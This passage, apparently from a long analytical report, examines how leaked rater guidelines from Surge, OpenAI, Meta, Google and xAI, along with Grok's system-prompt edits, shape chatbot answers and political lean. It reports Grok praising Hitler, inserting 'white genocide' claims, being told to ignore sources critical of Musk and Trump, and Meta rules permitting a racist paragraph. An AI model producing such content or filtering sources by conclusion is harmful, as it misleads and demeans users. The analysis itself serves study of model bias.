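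*SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, is a precedent for applying opt-outs outside pretraining. It excluded every question whose reference pages came from publishers that had opted out with Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, which reduced the test from 2,664 questions to 1,855. The explanation for Surge's list is still a guess, but anyone could test it by comparing the 181 entries with archived robots.txt files from the first half of 2025.

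### How a legal list becomes a list of trusted sources

Raters saw only a banned site's name, address and subject, with "Not Approved" beside it, whatever the reason for the ban. A rater could easily conclude that *The Lancet* was unreliable. Even a rater who knew the journal was reliable would have to write answers as if it were not, and the model learns from those answers without learning why the rater avoided it.

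Suppose a user asks whether a blood pressure pill was recalled last week, and why. The obvious sources are the FDA's recall notices and a news agency such as Reuters, but the list bans both. The Mayo Clinic, which is permitted, can explain what the drug does but is unlikely to cover last week's recall. PR Newswire may have the manufacturer's press release. A rater who bases a demonstration on the release will give the company's account of the defect, perhaps without the FDA's classification of how dangerous it is.

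If the rater instead compares an answer citing the FDA with one citing the press release, only the press release is a permitted source, so the preference label may also favour the manufacturer's version. A determined rater could spend extra time trying a site on neither list, such as the Associated Press, which the live check might allow.

For many other questions, the bans would make little difference. If the user had asked what the pill is for, the Mayo Clinic and the Merck Manuals would do as well as any banned site. A rater who needs a Supreme Court opinion can find it on Justia. The bans matter most for recent events and regulators' decisions, where there are few substitutes among the permitted sites.

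If enough demonstrations and labels follow this pattern, a model could learn a source preference that nobody intended, such as citing the CDC often and the FDA rarely. The leaked spreadsheet shows what Surge told its raters, but nothing public connects it to a particular Claude model or shows how many answers raters wrote or judged under it. There is also no public evidence that it changed what a Claude model believes. Researchers can test finished models for source preferences, but finding one would not show whether a list caused it.

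### What exclusions do to a model's knowledge

The legal scholar Amanda Levendowski argues in *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem* that copyright rules push developers towards data that is easy to get and legally safe, even when it is demonstrably biased. Researchers can measure part of what she describes by counting who opts out of crawling.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared reputable news sites with sites known for misinformation. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable sites and 9.1% of the misinformation sites completely blocked at least one AI crawler. In September 2023, 23% of the reputable sites did so. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti similarly found that 55.4% of outlets rated high for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 3.7% of those rated low.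 Politically neutral outlets blocked it more often (58.0%) than left-leaning (19.6%) or right-leaning ones (4.1%). Both studies used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, so any error in those ratings affects both results.

If the live check in Surge's tool looked only at opt-outs, it would reject a careful newspaper that blocks crawlers and accept a site full of falsehoods that allows them. Surge's permitted list contains no obvious misinformation sites, but it was only a set of examples.

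It is less clear that opt-outs are making training data worse. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined FineWeb, a large public collection of web text for training models. Between the 2020 and 2025 releases, the share of text from outlets with a high factual rating fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, while the share from highly partisan websites rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. They do not claim that blocking caused this. They also found no fall in educational quality, as scored by a language model. About 9.7% of the text has met the standard since 2022, up from 8.3% before.

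*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec et al., 2025) directly tested how excluding websites from training data affects a model. The researchers trained one model on a collection of educational web pages and another on the same collection without the sites that had opted out by January 2025, which removed 8% of the text. Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the first model averaged 42.5% and the second 42.8%, which is no real difference. Removing a further 1,158 news publishers gave an average of 42.6%. The researchers think the models could still learn the news from other sites, many of which republish it.

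The model without the opted-out sites did worse in narrower areas: recalling facts from tables and lists, and rejecting false claims written to fool language models. Fan and colleagues suspect that newspaper articles help models reject such claims. They also continued training a model that had seen 1.6 trillion tokens without the opted-out sites, either with or without the opted-out medical sites. Including the medical sites raised its score on a test drawn from biomedical research papers from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on public health and science questions from 44.5% to 46.9%. In a shorter run of 100 billion tokens, the score on the biomedical test did not improve.

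The models were tiny by current standards, at 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers do not know whether the gaps would grow or shrink in larger ones. The experiments also removed text from pretraining, whereas Surge's list restricted raters, who work on a model after pretraining. A model that read about an FDA decision in pretraining can still know about it even if raters later avoid the FDA's website. Republished copies helped fill the gaps in pretraining, but a rater can use a copy only if its page passes the check. Like the health-body rule, Surge's list was therefore more likely to change which sources a model cites than what it knows.

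### Surge's safety guidelines

Another Surge document became public days before the spreadsheet did. *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (Blum, 2025), an article in *Inc.*, describes 83 pages of guidelines that told raters which chatbot answers were unsafe. The document, last updated in July 2024, mostly relaxed earlier rules. Surge warned raters that if they kept marking answers they personally thought were fine as unsafe, they might be misreading the rules or "overthinking it."

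Many rulings depended on how a user phrased a request. A chatbot should refuse to tell a user how to break into an office building, but could describe the methods in general terms if the user asked how people do it. It could explain how manufacturers make guns and compare different kinds, but not give instructions for making a 3D-printed one. It should refuse to write an essay accusing all gay people of pushing an agenda, but it could tell an inoffensive joke about gay people. Futurism pointed out that the guidelines' rule against encouraging anything illegal is vague, because laws differ between countries.

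Other rules affect a model's claims more directly. Surge told raters to give weight to professional expertise and consensus in science and medicine. It prohibited medical advice altogether and said that a chatbot asked for it should refer the user to a healthcare professional. A model trained on this rule might decline to answer a question about a dose even if it could answer correctly.

Raters also had to mark claims about AI taking over the world as "Unrelated to Safety." Blum took this to mean that superintelligent AI is no cause for concern, and Thomas le Bonniec, a researcher on digital labour, told *Inc.* that it reflected a "techno-solutionist" outlook. Both infer a lot from a labelling rule, since Surge could tell raters that such claims were not dangerous content and still think they were true. But if raters never flag the subject, a model cannot learn from the safety labels to treat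 it with care.

Surge told *Inc.* that the document was several years old and purely for internal research. It said the examples were deliberately provocative so that its models could learn to recognize danger. The document was last updated only a year before the leak, although much of the text could have been older. Surge's clients included Google and OpenAI, but *Inc.* did not connect the guidelines to any client's model.

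## Contractor guides for Meta, Google and OpenAI

The guides that leaked from OpenAI's Project Lily in September 2026 are plainly for one product, ChatGPT, unlike Surge's safety guidelines. In the project, which is codenamed Lily, OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real users' conversations and rate the chatbot's replies. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) draws on instruction guides, Slack channels, real prompts, the rating system and a conversation with someone who works with the prompts.

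### What Project Lily's raters reward

In each task, the rater reads a prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of answers that ChatGPT has generated. The prompt may include a whole conversation, and some prompts come with a summary of what the user has asked before and roughly where they live.

The rater's summary can affect which answer they prefer. Suppose a user asks whether a mole that has changed colour is "probably fine". Two raters could both believe they were following the guide and still choose different answers. One who thinks the user wants reassurance may prefer a soothing answer, while one who thinks the user wants medical information may prefer an answer that lists the warning signs of skin cancer.

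One guide describes an excellent response as one that understands the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Cox also saw documents on making ChatGPT flatter users less and stop presenting itself as human. Several lawsuits allege that an earlier, overly flattering OpenAI model contributed to users' suicides. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which summarises the leak, adds that raters check for condescension, emojis and "AI-speak". ChatGPT is allowed to tell a user "I found some information", but not to start a sentence with "as a chef, I like to" or claim "I know what that's like".

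The ban on the chef line affects style, and it also makes answers more accurate. "As a chef, I like to rest a steak for ten minutes" combines cooking advice with a false claim that the speaker is a chef, and the rule removes only the false claim. If ChatGPT learns to avoid such claims however users phrase their questions, the rule will have changed what the model believes about itself.

Project Lily may leave other factual errors uncorrected. Its guide asks for accurate answers, but Tech Times UK reports that raters don't grade accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, and infers that separate teams check the facts. A friendly answer with the wrong tax deadline could therefore be rated above a stiff one with the right deadline. OpenAI might correct this with labels from another project, but outsiders can't tell how it combines the two sets.

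One unnamed reviewer told 404 Media, which published the leak, that the rules constantly change and often clash. The guide's wording makes this account plausible. For example, if a user shares a clumsy poem about a parent who has died, a rater has to decide whether praising it would be appropriately warm or just flattery.

OpenAI's reply was mostly about privacy. It told Cox that a model called Privacy Filter removes personal information before raters see a conversation, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. 404 Media also asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats. The company did not answer, but pointed to a help page after the article came out, according to The Next Web's *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Anthropic confirmed that it also has people review chats from users who have turned on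 the setting that allows it. The replies show that people review chats, but the content of OpenAI's guides is known only from the leaked documents and the people who work with them.

### What Meta counted as acceptable

In August 2025, Reuters obtained a leaked Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which Meta confirmed was authentic. Global News carries the Reuters report as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The document runs to more than 200 pages and defines which chatbot behaviour Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they build and train its AI products. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved the standards.

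Under the standards, a permitted answer is not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". A rater could therefore find two answers acceptable and still have to choose between them. If one did what the user asked and the other refused, the first would often look more helpful, so a rule that only permits a statement can end up encouraging it.

Meta's standards allowed Meta AI to write false content as long as it explicitly said the content was untrue. For example, it could add a disclaimer to an article alleging that a living British royal had chlamydia, a claim labeled "verifiably false" in the standards. A model that always adds the disclaimer does not believe the claim in the sense used here. But the disclaimer does little to protect the royal, because anyone can copy the article without it.

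Meta's standards prohibited hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people based on protected characteristics, such as race. This allowed Meta AI to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Reuters did not report that this paragraph needed a disclaimer. If it didn't, the standards treated a false rumour about one person more strictly than a racist claim about millions. OpenAI's 2023 political guidelines barred the assistant from judging any group as good or bad.

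A model trained under such a rule could learn to write the paragraph on request and still reject the claim when a user asks whether it is true. It could also carry some of the paragraph's racist assumptions into other answers. There is no public evidence either way about Meta AI. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School, who studies how technology companies regulate speech, was puzzled that Meta would allow the paragraph. She distinguished between a platform that lets a user post such material and a company whose product writes it.

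Meta's rule on advice also depended on wording. Meta AI could not use phrases such as "I recommend" to give definitive legal, healthcare or financial advice. "I recommend 400 mg" would break this rule, but "many adults take 400 mg" might not. A user could come away from either sentence with the same dose in mind, and the rule would not correct that dose if it were wrong.

The standards for images relied on examples of acceptable and unacceptable pictures. If a user asked for a picture of children fighting, a boy punching a girl in the face was acceptable, but a realistic image of one small girl impaling another was not. Such examples help raters agree on similar cases but are less useful for new kinds of requests, because raters must guess which difference between the pictures mattered.

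After Reuters sent its questions, Meta removed passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and acknowledged that the company had enforced those policies inconsistently. But a contractor who followed the document would have treated the passages as policy, even if Meta's other policies contradicted them. Stone also said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had flagged. These may include the examples about race and the royal, on which Meta did not comment. The company declined to provide the updated document.

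The software developer Simon Willison found the contents of Meta's rules grim but wished that companies published more such documents. He considered them some of the best documentation of how chatbots can be expected to behave (Willison, 2025, *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*). They are better evidence of what a company will tolerate than of what its chatbot does, especially when the company admits it enforces them unevenly.

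Documents from Scale AI, another Meta contractor, sorted prompts into tiers in 2025. If raters must reject every prompt in one tier, they produce no demonstrations or preference labels for it, so the model's answers on those subjects will depend on its other training. Meta has confirmed only the general arrangement. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that contractors help improve the quality of Meta's training data and that the company limits the personal information they see.

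### When a rule about tone removes a fact

Google instructed raters to flag "preachy" answers. Many users would welcome that, since chatbots often add moral advice that nobody asked for. But the same sentence can both lecture the user and give a useful warning.

Suppose a rater is comparing two answers to a user who takes the contraceptive pill and asks whether St John's wort helps with low mood. The first answer says it may help with mild depression, then adds, "Please be responsible and speak to your doctor before taking any supplement, as this one can make the pill less effective." The second is the same without that sentence. A rater who finds the sentence preachy flags the first answer and prefers the second.

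The rater objected only to being told to be responsible, but the preference label favours an answer that omits the interaction, which was the fact the user most needed. A reward model trained on many such labels could learn to give warnings low scores. A third answer could have stated the interaction without the lecture, but the rater had only two to choose from. A rater could also rewrite the first answer as a demonstration, keeping the fact and dropping the lecture.

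A separate "preachy" flag at least records what the rater disliked, as DeepMind's rule-by-rule labels did for Sparrow, but a flag on the whole answer doesn't show which words the rater objected to. A rubric could give credit for mentioning the interaction and deduct points for moralising, though its writer would have to know about the interaction. Under that rubric, the first answer would lose points for its tone but keep those for its content.

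In September 2025, the Guardian investigated the working conditions of the people who rate Google's AI, many of them at the contractor GlobalLogic. Its article, which Casilli reprints in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, describes thousands of "overworked, underpaid" workers. One of them, Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas, heard from a recruiter in spring 2024 about a job as a "writing analyst". She expected to write, but instead she rated and moderated AI output, at first including Google Gemini's summaries of meeting notes and chats. Her account has more weight than most in this area because she gave her name.

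A technical writer can check a meeting summary against the notes, but judging the answer about St John's wort takes medical knowledge or time to look it up. A rater with neither can still tell that the sentence sounds preachy, so tone may decide the comparison. How much damage a rule about tone can do therefore also depends on the rules for checking facts and for handling topics outside a rater's expertise.

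### How raters depart from the guides

Frequent rule changes can make labels inconsistent even if every rater follows the guide. Suppose raters choose the warmer of two answers 80% of the time under one version of a guide. OpenAI then decides that ChatGPT is too flattering and revises the guide, after which raters choose the warmer answer 20% of the time. If the developer trains on equal numbers of labels from both periods, the warmer answer is preferred in half of them, and the reward model learns no preference for or against warmth. Discarding the older labels avoids this but wastes the money spent on them.

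Time pressure encourages raters to judge what they can see quickly, such as length, tone and the presence of a citation. It also gives them a reason to hand the work to a chatbot. OpenAI's contractors may not do this, and an internal document that Cox obtained explains how reviewers should catch raters who do. Typical signs are repetitive words, heavy use of dashes and suspiciously quick work, but reviewers must judge the overall pattern rather than rely on one clue. They may not use AI detection tools, which the document calls unreliable, or any AI of their own, including Grammarly and translation software.

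Reviewers must not tell raters why they suspect them of using AI, because that would make AI use easier to hide. This rule also makes a false accusation hard to answer, since a rater who just happens to work fast and use dashes wouldn't know what to explain.

The ban on AI use appears in the document, and all three OpenAI contractors whom Cox interviewed confirmed it. Mercor, which employed two of them, said that its contracts prohibit AI use and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. Two of the three told Cox that contractors had lost work for using AI. One contractor admitted to using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. The number of contractors caught is much less certain. One unnamed contractor said that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, but neither OpenAI nor Mercor has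 published a count.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes deliberately picked the worst. They weren't sure how much difference this made, because hundreds of other people were rating too.

The arithmetic mostly supports that doubt. In the earlier example about citing a health agency, raters followed the guideline 80% of the time. That figure would fall to 77% if one rater in ten chose at random, and to 74% if one in ten reversed the choice an ordinary rater would have made. At β = 1, the trained model would still cite the agency about three-quarters of the time in either case.

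Raters who secretly use chatbots could do more harm than raters who choose at random, because their mistakes are likely to favor the same kind of answer. Suppose ordinary raters are evenly split between a long answer and a short one, but one rater in ten uses a chatbot that always prefers the long one. The long answer then wins 55% of the comparisons. At β = 0.5, a model that started out giving the two answers equally often would give the long one 60% of the time after training. If those same raters had chosen at random, the split would have stayed even.

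## xAI's instructions on politics and sources for Grok

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and promoted its chatbot, Grok, as an alternative to "woke" competitors such as ChatGPT. The company calls its raters tutors. In February 2025, Business Insider used internal files and conversations with seven current and former employees to describe the training document that new tutors had to read. The document singled out one side's politics as a source of error, unlike the published and leaked guides for ChatGPT and Meta AI. xAI also steered Grok through its system prompt, so a political shift in Grok's answers does not by itself show that tutors caused it.

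### What xAI told its tutors to flag

In the document, xAI told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" in Grok's answers. It defined wokeness as attention to important social issues, especially racial and social justice, and called it "a breeding ground for bias." xAI said Grok should avoid what it called "social phobias", such as racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism, unless a user brought them up. It also suggested avoiding political and climate "activism".

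Tutors rated answers against ten principles. Several, such as being unbiased and not preaching, could have come from OpenAI or Google. Others were particular to xAI, including "do not follow popular narratives uncritically" and a ban on impersonating Musk unless a user asked. Such short principles leave much to interpretation, so tutors probably learned more from the sample answers, some of which xAI labelled as violations of its principles and others as "a shining example of what Grok should be."

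One sample question was whether it is possible to be racist against white people. Grok had answered yes, then added that racism is often systemic and that its consequences may be different for marginalised groups. xAI rated this a violation. It objected that the word "however" undermined what should have been "a hard yes". It also faulted the answer for ignoring alternative perspectives, although the passage it objected to was the answer's only qualification.

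Another user asked what the US government was doing about the border crisis. Grok listed five kinds of measures, from hiring border agents to processing asylum claims. xAI rated this a violation too, because the answer left out the government's critics and so failed to give different viewpoints equal value. It had faulted the first answer for including a second view. The second user had asked only what the government was doing, which weakens a possible defense that the first question has a yes-or-no answer while the second concerns a disputed policy.

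Tutors who rewarded the "hard yes" would have made Grok less likely to add the point about systemic racism, perhaps in answers to other questions too. They would not have changed its answer to the question itself, since the answer is yes in both versions.

Some of xAI's rulings did not favour the right. It gave its top rating to an answer that called the "one-drop rule", under which a single Black ancestor made a person Black, antiquated and a justification for segregation. When asked whether misgendering people or nuclear war would do more harm, Grok was supposed to acknowledge that misgendering can be "hurtful and disrespectful" before explaining that the harms differ greatly in scale.

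### Opinions and false balance

According to the document, Grok should not "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias" or claim that "both sides have merit when, in fact, they do not." The two rules are compatible if tutors know which questions are settled. If a user believes NASA staged the moon landing, Grok can say that it didn't, because the landing is a matter of fact.

The rules are less clear on questions such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. A tutor who considers the evidence conclusive could mark a balanced answer as false balance, while another could mark a firm answer as an imposed opinion. OpenAI's 2023 guidelines were similarly unclear about questions that fall between controversial and settled. But xAI's tutors had also read that bias tends to come from wokeness, which gave them a reason to decide doubtful cases against answers that seemed woke.

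In the document, xAI criticised Grok's answer to a question about "Disney's diversity quota." Grok had claimed to have no personal opinions, then suggested that the quota "could be beneficial in creating meaningful representation." xAI called this a manipulative tactic. It also complained that Grok had discussed characters and storytelling when the question was about Disney's workforce. The rule against disclaiming opinions and then offering one is reasonable, but the choice of example is political. A tutor could find the same fault in an answer that disclaimed opinions and then criticised the quota, but the account of the document includes no such example.

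Late in 2024, xAI started a project on "political neutrality". Tutors wrote questions to challenge Grok on subjects such as feminism, socialism and gender identity, and then fine-tuned its responses. They watched for creeping political correctness, including unprompted use of terms like LGBTQ+. If most of the test questions were on subjects like these, the project would have found mistakes that favour the left but missed comparable ones in answers about subjects such as gun rights or nationalism.

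The same project taught Grok to be open to unproven ideas that others might dismiss as conspiracy theories. This instruction is more likely to change a model's beliefs than a rule about vocabulary is. When a tutor writes a demonstration that treats an unsupported claim as an open question, it trains Grok to express more doubt about the evidence against that claim.

### Truth-seeking and the "MAGA version of ChatGPT"

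Musk said he wanted "a maximum truth-seeking AI", and xAI promised that Grok would answer "spicy questions" that other systems reject. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, gave *Wired* a different rationale. He thought models should adapt to their users, which could include a slight bias towards Donald Trump "because he won the popular vote." An election result is not evidence of whether a claim is true. In Coyne's terms, truth-seeking requires tutors who supply evidence, while Hendrycks relies on the authority of voters. The "hard yes" ruling fits neither rationale, because it requires tutors to extend xAI's own judgment.

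Four workers told Business Insider that the training methods seemed to heavily favour the political right. One called the product "the MAGA version of ChatGPT" and thought xAI had designed its training for tutors to filter out people with left-leaning views. Another, who had worked elsewhere in the industry, called it "just very normal work". Both may be right, since rating answers against a company's examples is ordinary practice even when the examples are unusual. The workers spoke anonymously, but Business Insider confirmed their identities. xAI did not respond.

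Otto Kässi, a former University of Oxford researcher who has studied data annotation, saw the approach as a way to set Grok apart from other chatbots. Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethicist at Oxford, cautioned that little is known about how OpenAI or Meta trains chatbots on polarising issues. He would be surprised, however, if they told raters to allow openness to conspiracy theories.

### Changing the system prompt

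In February 2025, a user posting as Wyatt Walls shared screenshots of a line in Grok 3's system prompt. VentureBeat reported that the line instructed Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had made the change without asking for confirmation. According to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), xAI withdrew the line after users pointed it out, and Babuschkin said Musk was not involved.

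This line excluded sources by their conclusions, whereas Surge's list banned websites by address. If Grok found ten articles on who spreads the most misinformation and six of them named Musk, it would have to answer from the other four. The answer could cite sources for every claim and still be misleading, as with WebGPT's cherry-picked references.

In May 2025, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about baseball, animals and taxes. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and to stop employees from changing them without review. It made no similar promise about the tutors' instructions, and it has since sued California over a law requiring disclosures about training data.

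Over the next two months, xAI's published prompts increasingly told Grok to distrust the media. In May, xAI told it not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. In early July, xAI told it to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, considered the July version more aggressive than earlier ones. One user reported that Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

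On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames, and xAI temporarily took it offline. The timing makes the new prompt a likely cause, and Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond. But he also pointed out that xAI had trained Grok partly on posts from X, Musk's social network. Musk attributed the remarks to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts".

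xAI was changing Grok's training in the same period. In June, Musk asked X users for "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true, to use as training material. Their replies included the falsehoods that second-hand smoke is not real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. It is not known which replies, if any, xAI used. On July 9, the company replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4. Anyone who compared Grok's public answers in June with those in late July would therefore have compared different weights as well as different prompts.

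### What The New York Times measured

In September 2025, The New York Times published a test in which its reporters repeatedly asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. They used Grok's API, the interface for developers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* explains that they recreated earlier versions of Grok by supplying the system prompts xAI had used at different times.

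By July 11, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, mainly those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved left, most of them on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage FlowingData quotes. These counts don't measure how far the answers moved.

Grok's answers grew more conservative from May onwards, except immediately after the antisemitic posts in July, according to Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*. Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* notes that later changes brought the answers closer to neutral.

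Some changes followed Musk's complaints closely. When a user asked for the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Grok named misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would fix this by morning, and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates, one of Musk's frequent concerns (Here & Now, *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself*, 2025).

The Times test cannot isolate the tutors' part because it varied the prompt. Let π(y | q, p, w) be the probability that a model with weights w and system prompt p gives answer y to question q. Replaying two prompts, p₁ and p₂, through the same model measures:

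effect of the prompt = π(y | q, p₂, w) − π(y | q, p₁, w)

The tutors' work is part of w, which is the same in both terms. To measure the tutors' effect, someone would need a second set of weights, v, from the same training without their demonstrations and labels:

effect of the tutors = π(y | q, p, w) − π(y | q, p, v)

Only xAI could produce v. If the model behind the API also changed between runs, the comparison would mix the effect of the prompt with the effect of all the other training. The two effects may also interact. For example, tutors who rewarded blunt answers about race or gender could have made Grok respond more strongly to a line about political incorrectness, and the Times would have attributed the result to the prompt.

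The same reasoning applies to the answers that moved left. Social issues were a main concern of the tutor documents, but the leftward shift does not show that the tutors failed, because the test compared Grok under two prompts. A model can move left between prompts and still be further right than it would have been without tutors. Comparing Grok with other chatbots does not solve this, since they also differ in pretraining. Researchers attribute the left lean of most major chatbots partly to training data and partly to reinforcement methods that encourage "kind and fair" answers, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers*.

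### Recommending candidates in the 2026 midterms

Grok's political answers still did not always please conservatives. On election day in November 2025, users posted screenshots of Grok recommending Democrats after they uploaded sample ballots. PJ Media (2025), a conservative outlet, reported the complaints but got no specific recommendation for Virginia or New York when it tried this itself.

Convovo, a research and design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, ran a far larger test in October 2026 and published it as *Ask a Model to Take a Side*. It used the APIs of Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, with web search on, to ask whom to vote for in 479 congressional and governors' races. The prompt added, "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." Each model answered three times per race, giving 1,437 answers per model. The first two rows of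 the table use the count in 林 (2026), *AI也有政黨傾向？*, which is based on Convovo's published data. The other two come from a later test of 30 races without search, described in Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

| Test | Democrat | Republican | Other candidate | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, with search (answers) | 86 | 952 | 24 | 375 |
| GPT, with search (answers) | 1,082 | 29 | 13 | 313 |
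| Grok, without search (races) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| GPT, without search (races) | 24 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The study's best-known figures, 92% Republican for Grok and 97% Democratic for GPT, are shares of the answers that named a candidate from one of those two parties. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) mistakenly treats the first as a share of races. Counting every answer, Grok recommended the Republican 66% of the time and GPT recommended the Democrat 75% of the time. The lean is still very strong. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

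The models also searched differently. Grok looked for material on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT looked for positions on healthcare and abortion, and sometimes searched only for the Democrat. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the results for 39% of Grok's answers, and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, appeared in 23%. Grok also found nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia and on three outlets that have content deals with OpenAI, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit.

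Parikh concluded from the 30-race test that GPT's preference is "in the weights" and that for Grok "it really is the search pattern." A full run without search showed a similar contrast, with Grok declining all three times in 441 of the 479 races and GPT doing so in 43. However, 林 points out that these questions supplied the candidates' names and parties, which the original ones had not. They therefore differ from the main test in both search access and the information given.

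Parikh's conclusion about GPT is better supported than the one about Grok, because GPT kept choosing Democrats without search results to influence it. This still does not show how much the raters contributed, since pretraining also shaped the weights. The conclusion about Grok does not explain why Grok searched for crime and immigration. Its training could be responsible, and so could the roughly 1,240 tokens of extra input that accompanied every request to Grok, which the researchers had not written and could not see or remove. Grok may also have had a preference even though it refused to state one under those conditions.

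Grok doesn't always depend on conservative sources. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models a more open question about each of the 35 Senate races every day for 18 days. Grok's most-used news outlet was The New York Times. This is compatible with Convovo's result, because a campaign group's voter guide isn't a news outlet, but it suggests that asking for a recommendation affected where Grok looked. A prompt that calls the media biased also doesn't necessarily stop Grok from citing news outlets. Under the July 2025 wording, Grok could treat a newspaper's opinions as biased and still cite it for a candidate's record.

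The consumer apps for both models refused Convovo's question. OpenAI said the API "doesn't reflect the experience people have when they ask ChatGPT questions". *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026), a study of 160 users just before the election, supports the narrower claim that ChatGPT rarely tells people how to vote. It found an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Parikh later used simple prompts to get recommendations from both apps, and these recommendations largely matched the API results. SpaceXAI, which now develops Grok, did not reply to TechCrunch's questions about the study in time for publication.

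### Grokipedia's biographies

In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia of about 885,000 articles written by Grok. xAI presents it as less biased than Wikipedia, whose choice of sources Musk and others dispute. By March 2026, AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times, so its wording can reach people who never use Grok.

Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's biographies of 1,162 US politicians in February 2026 and 1,614 in November. For each sentence, a text classifier estimated the probability that the author supports conservatives and the probability that they support liberals. A biography's lean is the first probability minus the second, averaged over its sentences. Wikipedia's statement that Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio signed an abortion ban is neutral. Grokipedia's version begins "A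 longstanding pro-life advocate", and the classifier rated its author almost certain to support conservatives.

In February, 89% of Republicans' biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, by an average of 0.126. Democrats' biographies split almost evenly, with an average change of 0.001. This looks like favouritism towards Republicans, but the pattern changes when politicians are compared by ideology. For 1,022 people who had served in Congress, Koch and Posztos used a score based on their votes, which runs from about −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. The difference between the encyclopedias followed this line:

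Grokipedia's lean − Wikipedia's lean = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology score

The line crosses zero at about −0.30, so Grokipedia tends to move politicians who are left of that point further left and everyone else further right. Many Democrats are close enough to that point that their shifts cancel out in the average. Lean rose with ideology about twice as steeply on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia, and this held within each party.

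Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum and does not favour a party, but by their formula a Republican with a score of 0.4 moves right by 0.158, while a Democrat with a score of −0.4 moves left by only 0.024. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, used language models to judge how favourably each encyclopedia portrayed politicians, and found that Grokipedia was significantly more favourable to right-wing ones. The two studies measured different things, but both found a greater effect on the right.

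Musk's campaign spending does not appear to explain it. Biographies of 27 Republicans in races where his America PAC spent at least $100,000 shifted right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races where it spent nothing. The difference is well within the margin of error, although a sample this small could miss a modest bias.

Part of the stretch may come from content instead of slant, because the classifier cannot distinguish taking a politician's side from describing their positions. An article that spends three paragraphs on a senator's opposition to abortion could score as more conservative than one that spends a sentence on it, even if both are neutral. Koch and Posztos also suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. They could not tell whether other companies' models would do the same. The tutor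 documents do not explain the left half of the pattern well, since a model trained to avoid "woke ideology" should not make the most liberal politicians' biographies sound more liberal.

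## Experiments that trace instructions and labels into model judgments

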